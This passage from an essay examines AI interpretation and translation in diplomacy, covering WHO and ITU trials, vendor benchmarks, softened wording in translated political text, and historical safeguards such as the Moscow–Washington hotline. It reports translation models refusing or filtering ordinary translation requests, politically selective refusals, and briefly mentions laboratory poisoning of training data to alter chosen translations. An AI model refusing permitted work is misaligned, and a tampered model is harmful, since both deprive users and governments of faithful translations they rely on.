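In one of Braun and Singureanu's examples, an English sentence explained that a defendant is presumed innocent "unless and until the evidence satisfies you" of his guilt. The Romanian version was ungrammatical and said, roughly, that the evidence "pleases you". They found three serious errors in the 33-word sentence and deducted a total of 4.5 points. Under the formula, the sentence still scores about 86%, even though it no longer explains the burden of proof.

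In a 2024 study cited for comparison, professional conference interpreters scored about 98%. The AI system lost three to seven times as many points per word, although the speeches and conditions were different. When it interpreted from Romanian into English, most of the points it lost were for omissions. In other parts of the trial, it left out the question "Where had you been earlier that day?" entirely and reduced "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" to "Children."

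Small changes in meaning are harder to notice than silence in answer to a question, and automatic scoring can miss them too. COMET, a widely used automatic scoring program, gave 92 out of 100 to a translation that changed "Thank you. You may read it" to "Thank you. Maybe you read it".

### Results from companies that sell AI interpretation

AI translation looks much better in tests that vendors pay for. TechIntelPro's *DeepL Voice Tops Benchmark for AI Meeting Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark that DeepL, a translation company, commissioned from the research firm Slator. Twenty-eight professional linguists rated live translated captions in 14 language combinations without knowing which product had made them. DeepL's tool scored about 96 out of 100, while the captions built into Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom scored 87 to 89.

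The test covered captions, not spoken interpretation, and included no human interpreters. DeepL's product could use features such as glossaries, while its rivals ran on their standard settings. Even so, only 79% of DeepL's segments passed fully. The rivals scored in the high 80s, but only 42% of their segments passed fully, another sign that a system can average near 90 and still make errors in a large share of sentences.

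Wordly's *66% of Organizations Now Say AI Translation Outperforms Human Interpreters* (2026) reports a survey that Wordly commissioned from a research company. The company surveyed 205 people in the US and UK responsible for multilingual meetings or events at large organisations. Two-thirds thought AI translation and captions were better than human interpreters, and 25% preferred the interpreters.

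These are opinions that nobody checked against recordings. An organiser who speaks only English can see that the Arabic channel is running and costs less, but can't tell whether "Hamas" has become "Ifer". The survey does show why demand is growing, since 95% of respondents found AI cheaper and easier to set up. And 93% said it had noticeably improved in the past year, which fits what some diplomats had reported at a trial four months earlier.

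### A live trial at the International Telecommunication Union

On 20 January 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, tried AI captions and interpretation during a meeting of its working group on languages. According to ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (2026), some delegates noticed an improvement and welcomed more testing. They also cautioned that the quality wasn't good enough for formal meetings or for ITU's technical vocabulary. ITU's secretariat agreed that AI interpretation was unsuitable for technical and governing-body meetings, and said it was testing the technology only in informal groups. ITU's *Report on the Outcomes of the 17th Meeting* (2026) relayed the delegates' assessment to the ITU Council in March.

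The trial produced no scores, so it can't show how much the technology has improved since WHO's test. The objection about biased graders applies less here, because the judges were national delegates, whose jobs AI interpretation doesn't threaten. But they could judge only what they heard. A delegate notices a garbled technical term but not a believable error such as "to about 70%", so even their cautious assessment may be too favorable.

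### The rules at WHO and ITU

When WHO's interpreters wrote their report, the agency's guidance allowed AI interpretation only in internal meetings. They supported that limit and recommended that colleagues who understood the languages be present. WHO's guidance entry *Internal facing* (January 2026) still allows AI interpretation in staff meetings, as long as WHO has a corporate contract with the provider. The entry suggests a disclaimer but doesn't mention having a colleague present who knows the languages.

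For meetings with outsiders, the rules now seem looser. WHO's *External facing* (2026) allows AI interpretation "with supervision and editing", though staff should check with the Chief Interpreter. It bans tools that WHO's language staff haven't tested and approved. It also says the simultaneous nature of interpretation "prevents human review", which makes the required supervision and editing difficult. A supervisor can stop the machine or correct it aloud only after delegates have heard the error, and one person would struggle to monitor five languages at once.

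Written translation doesn't have this problem. WHO's *External facing* (2026) guidance requires the agency's translators to review and approve AI translations of official communications, publications and papers for its governing bodies.

ITU is less strict with its website. At the January meeting, its deputy head called it critical to keep a "human in the loop" in all AI tools, but the secretariat later explained that nobody checks a machine-translated web page before publication unless its creators ask. ITU had nearly 5,000 such pages and received about 1.7 million translation requests for web pages in a year. Delegates had found important errors in the Chinese and in Russian abbreviations. The secretariat can correct a page as soon as somebody reports a mistake, but readers have to notice it first.

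### Jobs in the UN's language services

Stéphane Dujarric, the UN Secretary-General's spokesperson, used the same phrase at UN headquarters on 24 November 2026, when a reporter asked whether AI was replacing staff. He said the aim was to make people more efficient, in translation among other things, "but always, always with a human in the loop", and not to eliminate jobs. When pressed, he acknowledged a staff cut of about 20% the year before and said technology had led to the "elimination of posts". The UN has also been short of money, so the 20% doesn't measure AI's effect.

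The quotations come from *Artificial Intelligence at UN* (Abdellaoui, 2026), an opinion piece by a staff representative who revises translations at the UN's Geneva office. The piece links to the UN's transcript of the briefing. According to a notice on *Noon Briefing by Stéphane Dujarric, Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2026), that site produces its transcripts by automatic speech recognition, and they aren't official records.

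Abdellaoui argues that AI can displace translators without anyone being fired. When translators retire, the UN leaves their posts empty, and the remaining staff have to translate more because managers expect AI to make up the difference. The department that runs UN conferences has raised its productivity standards partly on that basis. Abdellaoui asks whether anyone has independently measured the gains in all six languages, or counted the time translators spend finding and fixing AI errors.

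Abdellaoui has an obvious interest in the answer and gives no figures for lost translation posts. But the point about languages is sound, because the hospital studies found that the same system can do well in Spanish and badly in Chinese. A single daily target would therefore leave some translators with far more errors to correct in the same time. A reviser with a tight deadline is also more likely to miss subtle errors.

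The heads of the UN's agencies recently endorsed a framework for using AI in language services. It encourages consultation with staff and acknowledges a risk of "de-professionalization of the workforce". But it isn't binding, and according to Abdellaoui it guarantees nothing about staffing, recruitment or workload. Abdellaoui wants separate productivity standards for each language and a right for translators to reject unreliable AI output without being punished.

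Giving revisers the right to reject machine translations would do more for faithfulness than a general promise of human involvement, because a reviser who can't send back a bad translation can only take the blame for it. But this right would help only with written text, and the UN also needs people who can use it. Abdellaoui worries that translators who spend their first years approving machine output won't learn to recognise deliberately ambiguous wording that diplomats have spent weeks negotiating.

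## Slant and softened wording in translated political text

WHO's graders recorded how many errors Wordly made, but not whether the errors tended to shift the meaning in the same direction. That direction can matter more than the number of errors when a government reads another government's messages in translation. Readers may eventually learn to distrust a system that weakens some warnings and strengthens others, but a system that weakens nearly all of them gives a consistent picture of a milder opponent, and people usually trust a consistent source more.

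### Telling slant from chance

Suppose an auditor who knows both languages goes through a year of translated messages and finds ten errors of force, such as "grave concern" becoming "concern". All ten soften the message. If the system had no slant, each error would be as likely to harden a message as to soften it, like a coin toss. The chance that all ten would point the same way, in either direction, is

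$$2 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2%, so the auditor has good evidence of slant. Eight out of ten would be much weaker evidence, because a system without slant would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Mild slant takes a lot of reading to find. If 70% of a system's errors of force soften the message, the auditor needs about 50 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant. At one such error per hundred sentences, that means comparing 5,000 sentences with their originals.

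The calculation treats the errors as independent. If the system mistranslated one stock phrase ten times, the auditor has found only one error. The coin toss can also be the wrong comparison, because dropping words at random doesn't always soften and harden a text equally often. A diplomatic protest is full of words like "grave", "strongly" and "immediately" and has few whose loss would make it harsher, so random omissions will nearly always soften it. In a cautious text full of "perhaps" and "might", they would harden the message. The softened protest misleads its recipient whatever the cause, but a developer would need to fix the omissions, not a preference for mild language.

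Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, apply similar reasoning to stance, meaning whether a text is for or against something. One of their two tests, McNemar's test, excludes texts whose stance survived translation and compares how many shifted toward support with how many shifted toward opposition. They first deliberately distorted some translations by varying amounts and confirmed that the tests responded. They then tested twelve multilingual models and found that none reliably preserved stance in every language direction. This is a demanding standard, since a model fails if it is unreliable in just one direction, but the result does suggest that the problem isn't confined to one developer.

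### Emotion and politeness

*Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) compared three earlier, freely available translation models in five languages. Sentiment shifted in some of the translations, but not consistently in one direction.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026) tested how well specific emotions survive translation. The researchers had small language models translate texts into another language and back, then checked whether a classifier could still identify the emotion in each. They scored the classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For anger, F1 combines the share of angry texts the classifier finds with the share of its "angry" labels that are correct. Most emotions survived fairly well. The largest drops in F1 were 0.218 for desire, 0.175 for fear and 0.157 for anger.

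Fear and anger are the emotions a government would most want to recognise in a warning. But a lower score doesn't prove that the text became milder, because the classifier may have labelled anger as disgust. The loss could also have occurred when the text was translated back. Results varied by language even in the best set-up, which included an instruction to pay attention to emotion. The score for amusement barely changed when the text went through German, but fell from 0.82 to 0.70 through Spanish, the language in which AI did best in the hospital studies.

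Instructions can also change how polite a translation is. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five real emails by American employees into Japanese. Tone mattered in these emails, which included refusing a request and disagreeing with a supervisor. The researchers tried a plain translation request, a prompt identifying the recipient as a Japanese colleague, and a prompt explaining Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated the tone. Tailored prompts could make the emails fit Japanese norms better.

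Five emails are a very small sample, and an office worker may welcome the help. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who answers a question about a deadline with "It is possible" to signal hesitation, which an American could easily take for a yes. A literal translation loses the hesitation. However, a foreign ministry that has decided to be blunt doesn't want a system to make its refusal courteous. The operator of a translation service could add an instruction such as "keep the tone constructive" with good intentions, and neither government would see it.

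### Threats and insults

Some language models refuse to translate abusive text at all. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, tested this on social media posts and other online comments in 17 languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused to translate some of them, but it refused less often in every language after the researchers trained it further on translation examples. People who checked a sample of the texts it had first refused found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

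Refusals by older models could be arbitrary. According to *MultiSlav* (2025), GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. A safety filter allowed the sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to be translated into Polish but not into Czech. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024), a model declined to translate a phrase into Russian because it contained profanity. These models are now out of date, and a refusal is easier for the recipient to notice than a threat translated as a mild complaint.

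Experiments on that kind of softening are scarce. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, explains part of the reason. It distinguishes "added toxicity", where the translation is more abusive than the original, from "deleted toxicity", where it is less abusive. The researchers consider both critical but concentrate on added toxicity, partly because users find it more objectionable. That makes sense for a consumer product, but between hostile governments, deleting a threat may be just as dangerous as adding one.

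The Meta experiment offers some indirect evidence against heavy softening. In 13 of 16 languages, translating posts into English and then running an English abuse detector worked better than running a general-purpose detector on the originals. If translation had removed most of the abuse, the English detector would have had little to detect. But a threat can lose much of its force and still count as abusive, so the result doesn't rule out milder changes.

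### Hedges and modal verbs

There is even less evidence on hedges. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) found in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* that machine translation, unlike human translation, narrowed the range of meanings in a text. This was especially true for epistemic words, which express how certain a speaker is.

A smaller range of wording can make claims sound either stronger or weaker. If a system translates "we believe", "we suspect" and "it appears" with the same verb, some statements will sound surer than they should and others less sure. These distinctions matter in intelligence reports, and when a government accuses a neighbour of something it can't yet prove. To learn which way current systems err, researchers would have to count how often they strengthen or weaken "may", "should", "must" and similar words across a large set of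 sentences. Such counts for political text are hard to find in published work.

### Names and political terms

Researchers have given more attention to choices between politically loaded terms. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) examined how three models translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English. The terms included "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 leaned left when translating into English and right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 followed the originals more closely.

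ChatGPT-4's lean reversed with the direction of translation, so it more likely came from adopting the usual vocabulary of the target language than from a fixed political preference. NHK's subtitles did the same with the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands. In messages between two governments, this would make each side sound closer to the other's views than it is. An auditor who combined results from both directions might find no slant, because the two leans would cancel out. Back-translation could also hide the slant if the Israeli term returned when the text was translated back into Hebrew. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific results may no longer hold.

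The language of a question can also strongly affect a model's answer about a territorial dispute. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports a test of Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA. Asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the question was in Simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses. The probability was 0.06 in Traditional characters, which Taiwan uses, and 0.03 in English. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 15 of 17 chat models changed their answers on Taiwan's sovereignty when the questions switched between Chinese and English.

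Similarly, *The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) found that equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian produced political analyses of the same Ukrainian civil society document with substantially different conclusions. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* starts from neutral English statements about events in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Models showed stable leanings towards one side's wording, and the features examined included place names.

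Smirnov's models were writing analyses and NVIDIA's was answering a question, so neither result measures slant in translation. The source text limits what a model can write when it translates, so a sentence that says Taiwan is independent leaves little room for the model's own answer. Slant is more likely when the source is vague or the target language has two names for the same place, because the wording then depends on the model's habits.

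The effect of a model's country of origin is clearest in what the model refuses to write. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, including claims about the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those about China. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the China requests than for the harmless ones, while for ten of the 19 models the drop was less than 10 points. Part of the effect came from filters that the companies run around their models. The benchmark didn't involve translation, but a similar filter on a translation service could block the translation of a diplomatic protest about Xinjiang.

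Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The models often guessed one. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, all eight tended to choose Russian. When it was in Hebrew, they chose Arabic.

Chinese models generally picked from a wider range of languages than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which more often asked what the user meant. But Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite behaved like the Chinese models in this respect, and no model defaulted to the language of the country that built it. The 15,680 responses are less informative than their number suggests, because Gorovaia and colleagues ran each of 1,568 combinations of model and request ten times, at a setting that makes the answers nearly identical. The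 experiment shows that one loaded word can lead a model to make a political guess, but not that the model would slant its translation of the recipe or any other text.

Apart from slant, politicians outside the mainstream may also get worse translations. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had five small and medium-sized models translate European Parliament speeches from 2011 in all 420 directions between 21 languages. For each direction, they ranked eight political groups by an automatic quality score, giving 7 points to the best-translated group and 0 to the worst. With COMET as the scorer, the centre-right European People's Party averaged 5.8 to 6.7 points and the left-wing GUE/NGL group 0.3 to 0.9.

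Rankings make small differences look large. On another score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, one model's translations into English got 41.6 for the Socialists and 39.8 for GUE/NGL. The groups also talk about different subjects, but Lerner and Yvon found that party still mattered after they allowed for topic. More translation errors could make a radical politician's speech sound less competent without making it milder.

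The main counterevidence comes from Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026). *ETHICA-MT* tested current models in six languages on situations in which a translator's duties conflict, and found that they mostly default to representing the source text faithfully. Human translators debate this choice. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes schools of translation ethics that allow a translator to change a text at the client's request, or to refuse to translate it for social justice reasons. The *ETHICA-MT* finding makes it less likely that models soften text deliberately. It is weaker evidence against habits such as preferring the common name for an island, because a model that defaults to faithful translation can still use that name.

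### Gemini and two UN resolutions

The most direct evidence on diplomatic text is a small comparison by Habtoor, Fallata and Alowedi, *AI Translation in the Diplomatic Field*, published in January 2026. They asked Google's Gemini to translate two draft UN General Assembly resolutions from English into Arabic, one on the occupied Syrian Golan and one on decolonisation. Their prompt also told it to "consider any cultural references and political or diplomatic terminology". They compared the output with the English text and the UN's official Arabic version.

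Gemini handled many standard phrases well, including "eradicating colonialism in all its forms and manifestations". The following examples, with the Arabic put back into English, are among those that Habtoor and colleagues criticise:

| English resolution | Official Arabic | Gemini's Arabic | Change, in the researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "grave concern" | "extreme concern" | "concern" | Softer |
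| "under continued Israeli military occupation" | "still under continuing Israeli military occupation" | "still subject to Israeli military occupation" | Loses "continued" |
| "Calls upon Israel" | "Requests Israel" | "Appeals to Israel" | Softer |
| "rescind forthwith its decision" | "cancel its decision immediately" | "withdraw its decision immediately" | Less urgent |
| "that purport to alter" | "with the aim of altering" | "that claim to alter" | More sceptical |
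| "Requests the Special Committee to continue to examine" | "Requests the Special Committee to continue studying" | "Decides to continue studying" | No longer a request |

The missing "grave" is the clearest case of softening. Diplomats choose carefully between "concern", "serious concern" and "grave concern", and a reader of Gemini's version would think the Assembly's concern was a step or two milder than it had stated. In another passage, "Decides to entrust the Special Committee" became "decides to push forward", which leaves out who is supposed to do the work.

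Other criticisms are less convincing. The official Arabic is also a translation, so a difference from it isn't automatically an error. "Purport" implies doubt in English, and Gemini's "claim" arguably keeps that doubt better than the official "with the aim of". Gemini's verb for "calls upon" is common in UN Arabic. Both versions of the demand to rescind the decision include a word for "immediately". And "still" conveys much of the meaning of the missing "continued".

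The examples don't establish a slant, even on the researchers' own reading. If the first four in the table count as softer and the last two as firmer, a system with no slant would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time.

Habtoor and colleagues chose the texts for their diplomatic language and used one prompt. They didn't report which version of Gemini they used, how many sentences they checked or how many were correct. Their examples can show that Gemini made a particular mistake, but not how often it makes such mistakes. The resolution may also have been easier to translate than a confidential letter, because the General Assembly passes one on the Golan every year in much the same words. Gemini's training data probably included earlier official translations, but its own translation still lost the word "grave".

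### Deliberate ambiguity

Negotiators sometimes agree on a phrase because it can mean two things. Each government can then accept the meaning it prefers and postpone the argument. A translation can preserve the ambiguity only if the other language has a phrase with the same two meanings, and often it doesn't. The translator then has to pick one meaning or write something so awkward that readers suspect a hidden meaning.

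A famous example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted in November 1967 after the Six-Day War. The English text calls for "withdrawal of Israeli armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The drafters deliberately left out "the" before "territories", and Israel has argued that the resolution therefore doesn't require it to leave all of them. The French version has *des territoires occupés*, which most naturally means "from the occupied territories" and so suggests all of them. *De territoires occupés* would have suggested only some. Russian has no articles, so its version leaves the question open. Governments and lawyers have argued over the difference ever since.

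An AI system translating that sentence into French would have to choose between *des* and *de*. It would probably use the more natural wording, and readers couldn't tell from the finished sentence that the system had taken a position in a dispute. Most models did something similar with the Latin oracle in the first section, adding commas that settled whether the soldier would come home.

A human translator faces the same choice but may know the history of the negotiations, and can ask the drafters or add a note. A user could tell a language model to flag every ambiguous phrase, but ordinary sentences are full of harmless ambiguities, and the text alone rarely shows which ones the negotiators intended. There seem to be no systematic tests of how AI handles negotiated ambiguity. Carnegie Council's *Forecasting Scenarios from the Use of AI in Diplomacy* (2024) lists ambiguous negotiating text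 among the causes of confusion in an imagined trade negotiation between the Netherlands and Greece. It puts the scenario's likelihood within five years at 0.75, where 1 means certain, based on judgement at a workshop.

### Tampering

The slant described so far can arise unintentionally from training data or ordinary habits of language, but someone could also create it on purpose. In laboratory experiments, researchers have tampered with training data to make a system change specific translations they had chosen. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone doing this to a translation system that governments use with each other, although a successful attack might not become public.

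It can be hard to tell tampering from accident. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. Some Ukrainians had used the nickname since Russia annexed Crimea. Google said the error had arisen automatically from patterns in the documents its system had learned from. Users couldn't have checked that explanation from the output alone. A subtler change, such as "demands" becoming "requests" in messages from one country, would probably have lasted much longer.

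### Human translators change the tone too

An interpreter who has to repeat an insult to someone's face has a reason to soften it, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a perfectly neutral human. Comstock and colleagues found that human and machine translation both shifted a text's emotional vocabulary towards what is usual in the target language. *Modifying stance in media translation* describes how news translators' decisions about what to highlight, obscure or leave out affect the stance of the translation. This evidence concerns written translation, where the translator has time to reconsider, and it doesn't show whether people or current AI systems soften diplomatic messages more.

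A translation model's slant could spread more widely than an interpreter's. An interpreter who softens threats affects only the meetings they attend, and other interpreters have different habits. If many embassies use the same model, they all receive the same slant and won't find it by comparing their translations. The slant may also affect analysts' work. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, note that researchers who track conflict around the world often rely on machine translation but rarely evaluate its quality.

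A model is much easier to test than an interpreter, however, because it can translate far more text in the same time. A foreign ministry with a few bilingual staff could have an AI system translate 5,000 warnings in an afternoon, then translate them again with the countries' names swapped to see if the tone changes. It could run this test before using the system and again after every update.

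## How governments have arranged translation between them

Governments worried about slanted and altered translations long before software produced them. Their usual precaution is to avoid relying on a single intermediary, a person or system that translates and relays messages between two parties. In talks, treaties and crisis messages, each government tries to have its own person who understands the other side's original words.

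### Two interpreters in the room

When two leaders who don't share a language hold formal talks, each normally brings an interpreter, who usually translates their own leader's words. For example, when an American president speaks in English, the American interpreter repeats the statement in Russian. The Russian interpreter, who works for the listener, hears both versions and can notice if "may" becomes "will".

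This protection is uneven, because the listener's interpreter has more reason to correct some errors than others. A Russian interpreter would probably question a translation that made an American offer sound worse than it was, but might keep quiet about one that made an American complaint sound milder.

Leaders have sometimes relied solely on the other side's interpreter. In the 1970s, Richard Nixon held private talks with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev using only the Soviet interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, partly to keep the State Department from learning what they discussed. Sukhodrev was excellent, but Nixon could not check the translation. At a dinner in Hamburg in 2017, Donald Trump talked to Vladimir Putin through Putin's interpreter because the American interpreter seated near Trump spoke Japanese, not Russian.

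### Steve Witkoff and the Kremlin's interpreters

In May 2025, NBC News reported that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy for ending the war in Ukraine, had met Putin three times without his own interpreter. Witkoff doesn't speak Russian. According to a summary by the American Translators Association, he relied on the Kremlin's interpreters for several hours on 11 February, 13 March and 11 April.

The objections came mostly from former diplomats. Two former ambassadors told NBC that Witkoff might miss nuances and couldn't independently verify what he heard. A Western official pointed out that Putin and the interpreters could talk to each other in Russian without Witkoff understanding them. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia who speaks Russian, said that he had heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings and that "the language is never the same".

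McFaul also said that after a meeting he used to go over the conversation with the American interpreter to get the official record right, which he couldn't have done with a Russian official. Colleagues who weren't in the room depend on that record. A rewritten copy of the story, NBC News Clone's *Trump envoy relied on Kremlin interpreter in meetings with Putin*, quotes McFaul asking how Keith Kellogg, then the US envoy to Ukraine, could otherwise know what Witkoff had agreed to.

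A White House spokesperson replied that Witkoff "abides by all security protocols in coordination with the State Department", without denying that he used the Kremlin's interpreters or explaining why. In an April 2025 New York Post report cited by the Kyiv Independent, sources said the interpreters were among White House officials' concerns about him.

None of these reports identifies a sentence that the Kremlin's interpreters got wrong, and the interpreters had good reason to translate Putin's demands accurately if he wanted Washington to meet them. But Witkoff couldn't check the translation, while Russia could check it in both directions. Putin speaks some English, and at a fourth meeting, on 25 April, he sat with Yuri Ushakov, who had been Russia's ambassador in Washington for ten years.

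A Kremlin video of that fourth meeting shows a woman joining Witkoff's side of the table. He points at her and says, "Interpreter? From the embassy? OK." American officials didn't identify her to NBC. The New Times' *At the negotiations in Moscow, the interpreter for Trump's special envoy* (2025) reports that Witkoff's interpreter worked for Russia's foreign ministry and for RT, a Russian state broadcaster. If so, his interpreter wasn't an independent check on the translation, even though she sat on his side of the table.

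Another meeting, in August 2025, led to a dispute over what Putin had offered. Witkoff gave allies the impression that Russia might withdraw from two Ukrainian regions, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, then retracted this on 8 August. Ukrainska Pravda's *Trump's envoy Witkoff may have misunderstood Putin's demands regarding ceasefire in Ukraine* (2025) cites anonymous sources of the German tabloid Bild, who said that Putin had talked of a "peaceful withdrawal" of Ukrainian troops, but Witkoff thought he meant Russian ones.

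The phrase doesn't specify whose troops would leave, so even a faithful translation could have caused the misunderstanding. A translation error or a mistake by Witkoff could also have caused it. According to Reuters, as cited by the Kyiv Independent, he had gone without a State Department notetaker, so his colleagues had no official American notes to consult.

By September 2026 he was accompanied by staff from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Treasury, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Witkoff and Kushner meet with Putin about ending Ukraine war* (2026). But having an American interpreter didn't guarantee a faithful translation either. Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *USA's tolk ændrede amerikanernes budskaber under fredsforhandlinger med Putin*, reports that two Finnish news organisations examined the talks of 12 November 2026 and found that the American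 side's interpreter had changed several of the envoys' messages by using terms friendly to Russia instead of translating literally.

The interpreter may have wanted to avoid giving offence, or may have used the words usual in Moscow, much as ChatGPT-4 adopted the usual political vocabulary of Hebrew or English. Either way, the Russian interpreter had little reason to object to a version that suited Russia, and an American who spoke no Russian couldn't have noticed.

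RT's *El inesperado protagonista de la cumbre en Moscú* (2026) reports that after the November talks Witkoff called the Russian side's interpreter, Alexei Sadykov of the foreign ministry, a legend. It also quotes an online admirer who liked how Sadykov struck the table with a firmness bordering on a threat. If Putin hadn't struck the table himself, Sadykov added the gesture, and a transcript wouldn't show it.

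Small changes in translation can also work against Russia. At a September meeting with Putin, Witkoff said this story would be "on top" among those he would tell his grandchildren. The Russian translation made it one of the best and most memorable. Tyulyubaeva (2026) reports in *Симоньян уточнила перевод слов Уиткоффа на встрече с Путиным* that Margarita Simonyan, RT's editor-in-chief, complained that this weakened the compliment.

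Official records can differ even when the interpretation was right. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin 'embellishes' Trump's address to Putin in transcript of trilateral summit* (2026) cites a finding by the Russian outlet Agentstvo that the Kremlin, in its transcript of talks in Shenzhen, had changed how Trump addressed Putin. Journalists could catch these changes because cameras had recorded the speakers, but only the people in the room can catch changes to what was said in the private part of a meeting.

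### Treaties with several originals

A disagreement about a treaty's wording can surface years after the negotiators have gone. In May 1889, Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Amharic text of Article 17 allowed Emperor Menelik II to conduct foreign relations through Italy. Italy read its own text as requiring him to do so, and told other governments that Ethiopia was an Italian protectorate.

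Another article stated that the two versions agreed perfectly and were equally valid. Menelik repudiated the treaty, and in 1896 his army defeated Italy's at Adwa. Historians still argue over whether the Italian negotiator created the difference on purpose. The mismatch gave Italy a legal claim more than a reason for war, since Italy had colonial ambitions that a better translation wouldn't have removed.

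Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the modern rules for multilingual treaties. Each language version that the parties adopt has equal authority unless they agree that one should prevail. A later translation is authoritative only if they agree that it is. Lawyers start by presuming that all the authoritative texts mean the same thing.

If the language versions of a treaty differ, people interpreting the treaty first try the ordinary methods, such as reading the words in context and consulting the drafting history. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose. They don't automatically choose the meaning that most versions share, or the narrowest one.

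A death penalty case at the International Court of Justice shows how this works. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them of their right to contact their consulate. It executed Karl in February 1999. On 3 March, hours before Walter was due to be executed, the court ordered that the United States should do everything it could to delay the execution, but Arizona executed him anyway.

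Germany argued that the United States had broken a binding order. The answer depended on Article 41 of the court's Statute, which is part of the UN Charter and has equally authentic English and French texts:

| English text | French text | Literal meaning of the French |
|---|---|---|
| "power to indicate" measures | *pouvoir d'indiquer* | power to indicate |
| measures "which ought to be taken" | *doivent être prises* | must be taken |
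| notice of "the measures suggested" | *l'indication de ces mesures* | the indication of these measures |

The United States relied on the English text. "Ought" and "suggested" sound like advice, and the drafters could have created an obligation by writing "order" and "must". The French *doivent* ("must") implies an obligation, although *indiquer* is as mild as "indicate".

In its 2001 judgment, the court found that the texts weren't in complete harmony and looked to the purpose of the Statute, which is to let the court settle disputes through binding decisions. It couldn't do that if a government was free to destroy the thing in dispute before the judges ruled. The drafters had preferred *indiquer* to *ordonner* ("order") because the court had no means of enforcement, but an order can be binding even if nobody can enforce it. The court ruled that its orders were binding and that the United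 States had violated this one.

The difference between "ought" and "must" is about as large as the one between "may" and "will" in the invented warning about Port Velin. It had been in the Statute for decades, even though lawyers had studied the text closely in both languages. Having two originals didn't prevent the mismatch, but each side could read both, and they had a court and a rule for resolving it. The court took two years to give an answer, by which time Walter LaGrand was dead, and a commander deciding whether to fire on a ship needs an answer much sooner.

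### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in full. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies. It carried text, although films often show it as a red telephone.

Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow sends its messages in Russian and Washington sends its in English. The Soviet Union gave the Americans four sets of Russian teleprinter equipment and received four English sets in return. The annex doesn't assign the translation to anyone, but the recipient has to do it because every message arrives in the sender's language.

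On the hotline, the receiving government translates each message, unlike in talks, where the speaker's interpreter usually does. Neither government has to trust a translation made by the other. A translator in Washington who is unsure about a Russian verb can ask a colleague, check earlier messages or tell the president that the word has two meanings. The disadvantage is that the sender never sees the translation and so can't correct it.

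The two governments were just as careful about encryption. Each prepared the keys for its own outgoing messages on reels of tape. The Americans passed their tapes to Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviets passed theirs to Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* updated the arrangements and specified one-time tape, which uses each stretch of key only once. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and many people along the route might have wanted to read the messages. One-time tape hides a message very well, but on its own it doesn't prove that the message is unaltered.

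Text had several advantages over voice. A telephone call would have needed instant interpretation when both leaders were most tired and frightened. An offhand remark or a sharp tone might also have been mistaken for policy. With a written message, the sender could choose each word, the recipient's translators could take a few more minutes, and both governments kept an exact copy. Text also avoids speech recognition, where many of the mistakes in the WHO test began.

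During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used the hotline to keep the Soviets from misreading the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department account. On 10 June, Premier Alexei Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped its operations, the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Officials in the White House Situation Room later recalled that Llewellyn Thompson, then the US ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text and confirmed that it included the word "military".

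Thompson's check probably took less than a minute. It was possible because the Americans had Kosygin's own words and a senior official who could read them. With only an English version from Moscow or from a shared translation service, he could not have checked whether the translation was right.

### "Mokusatsu"

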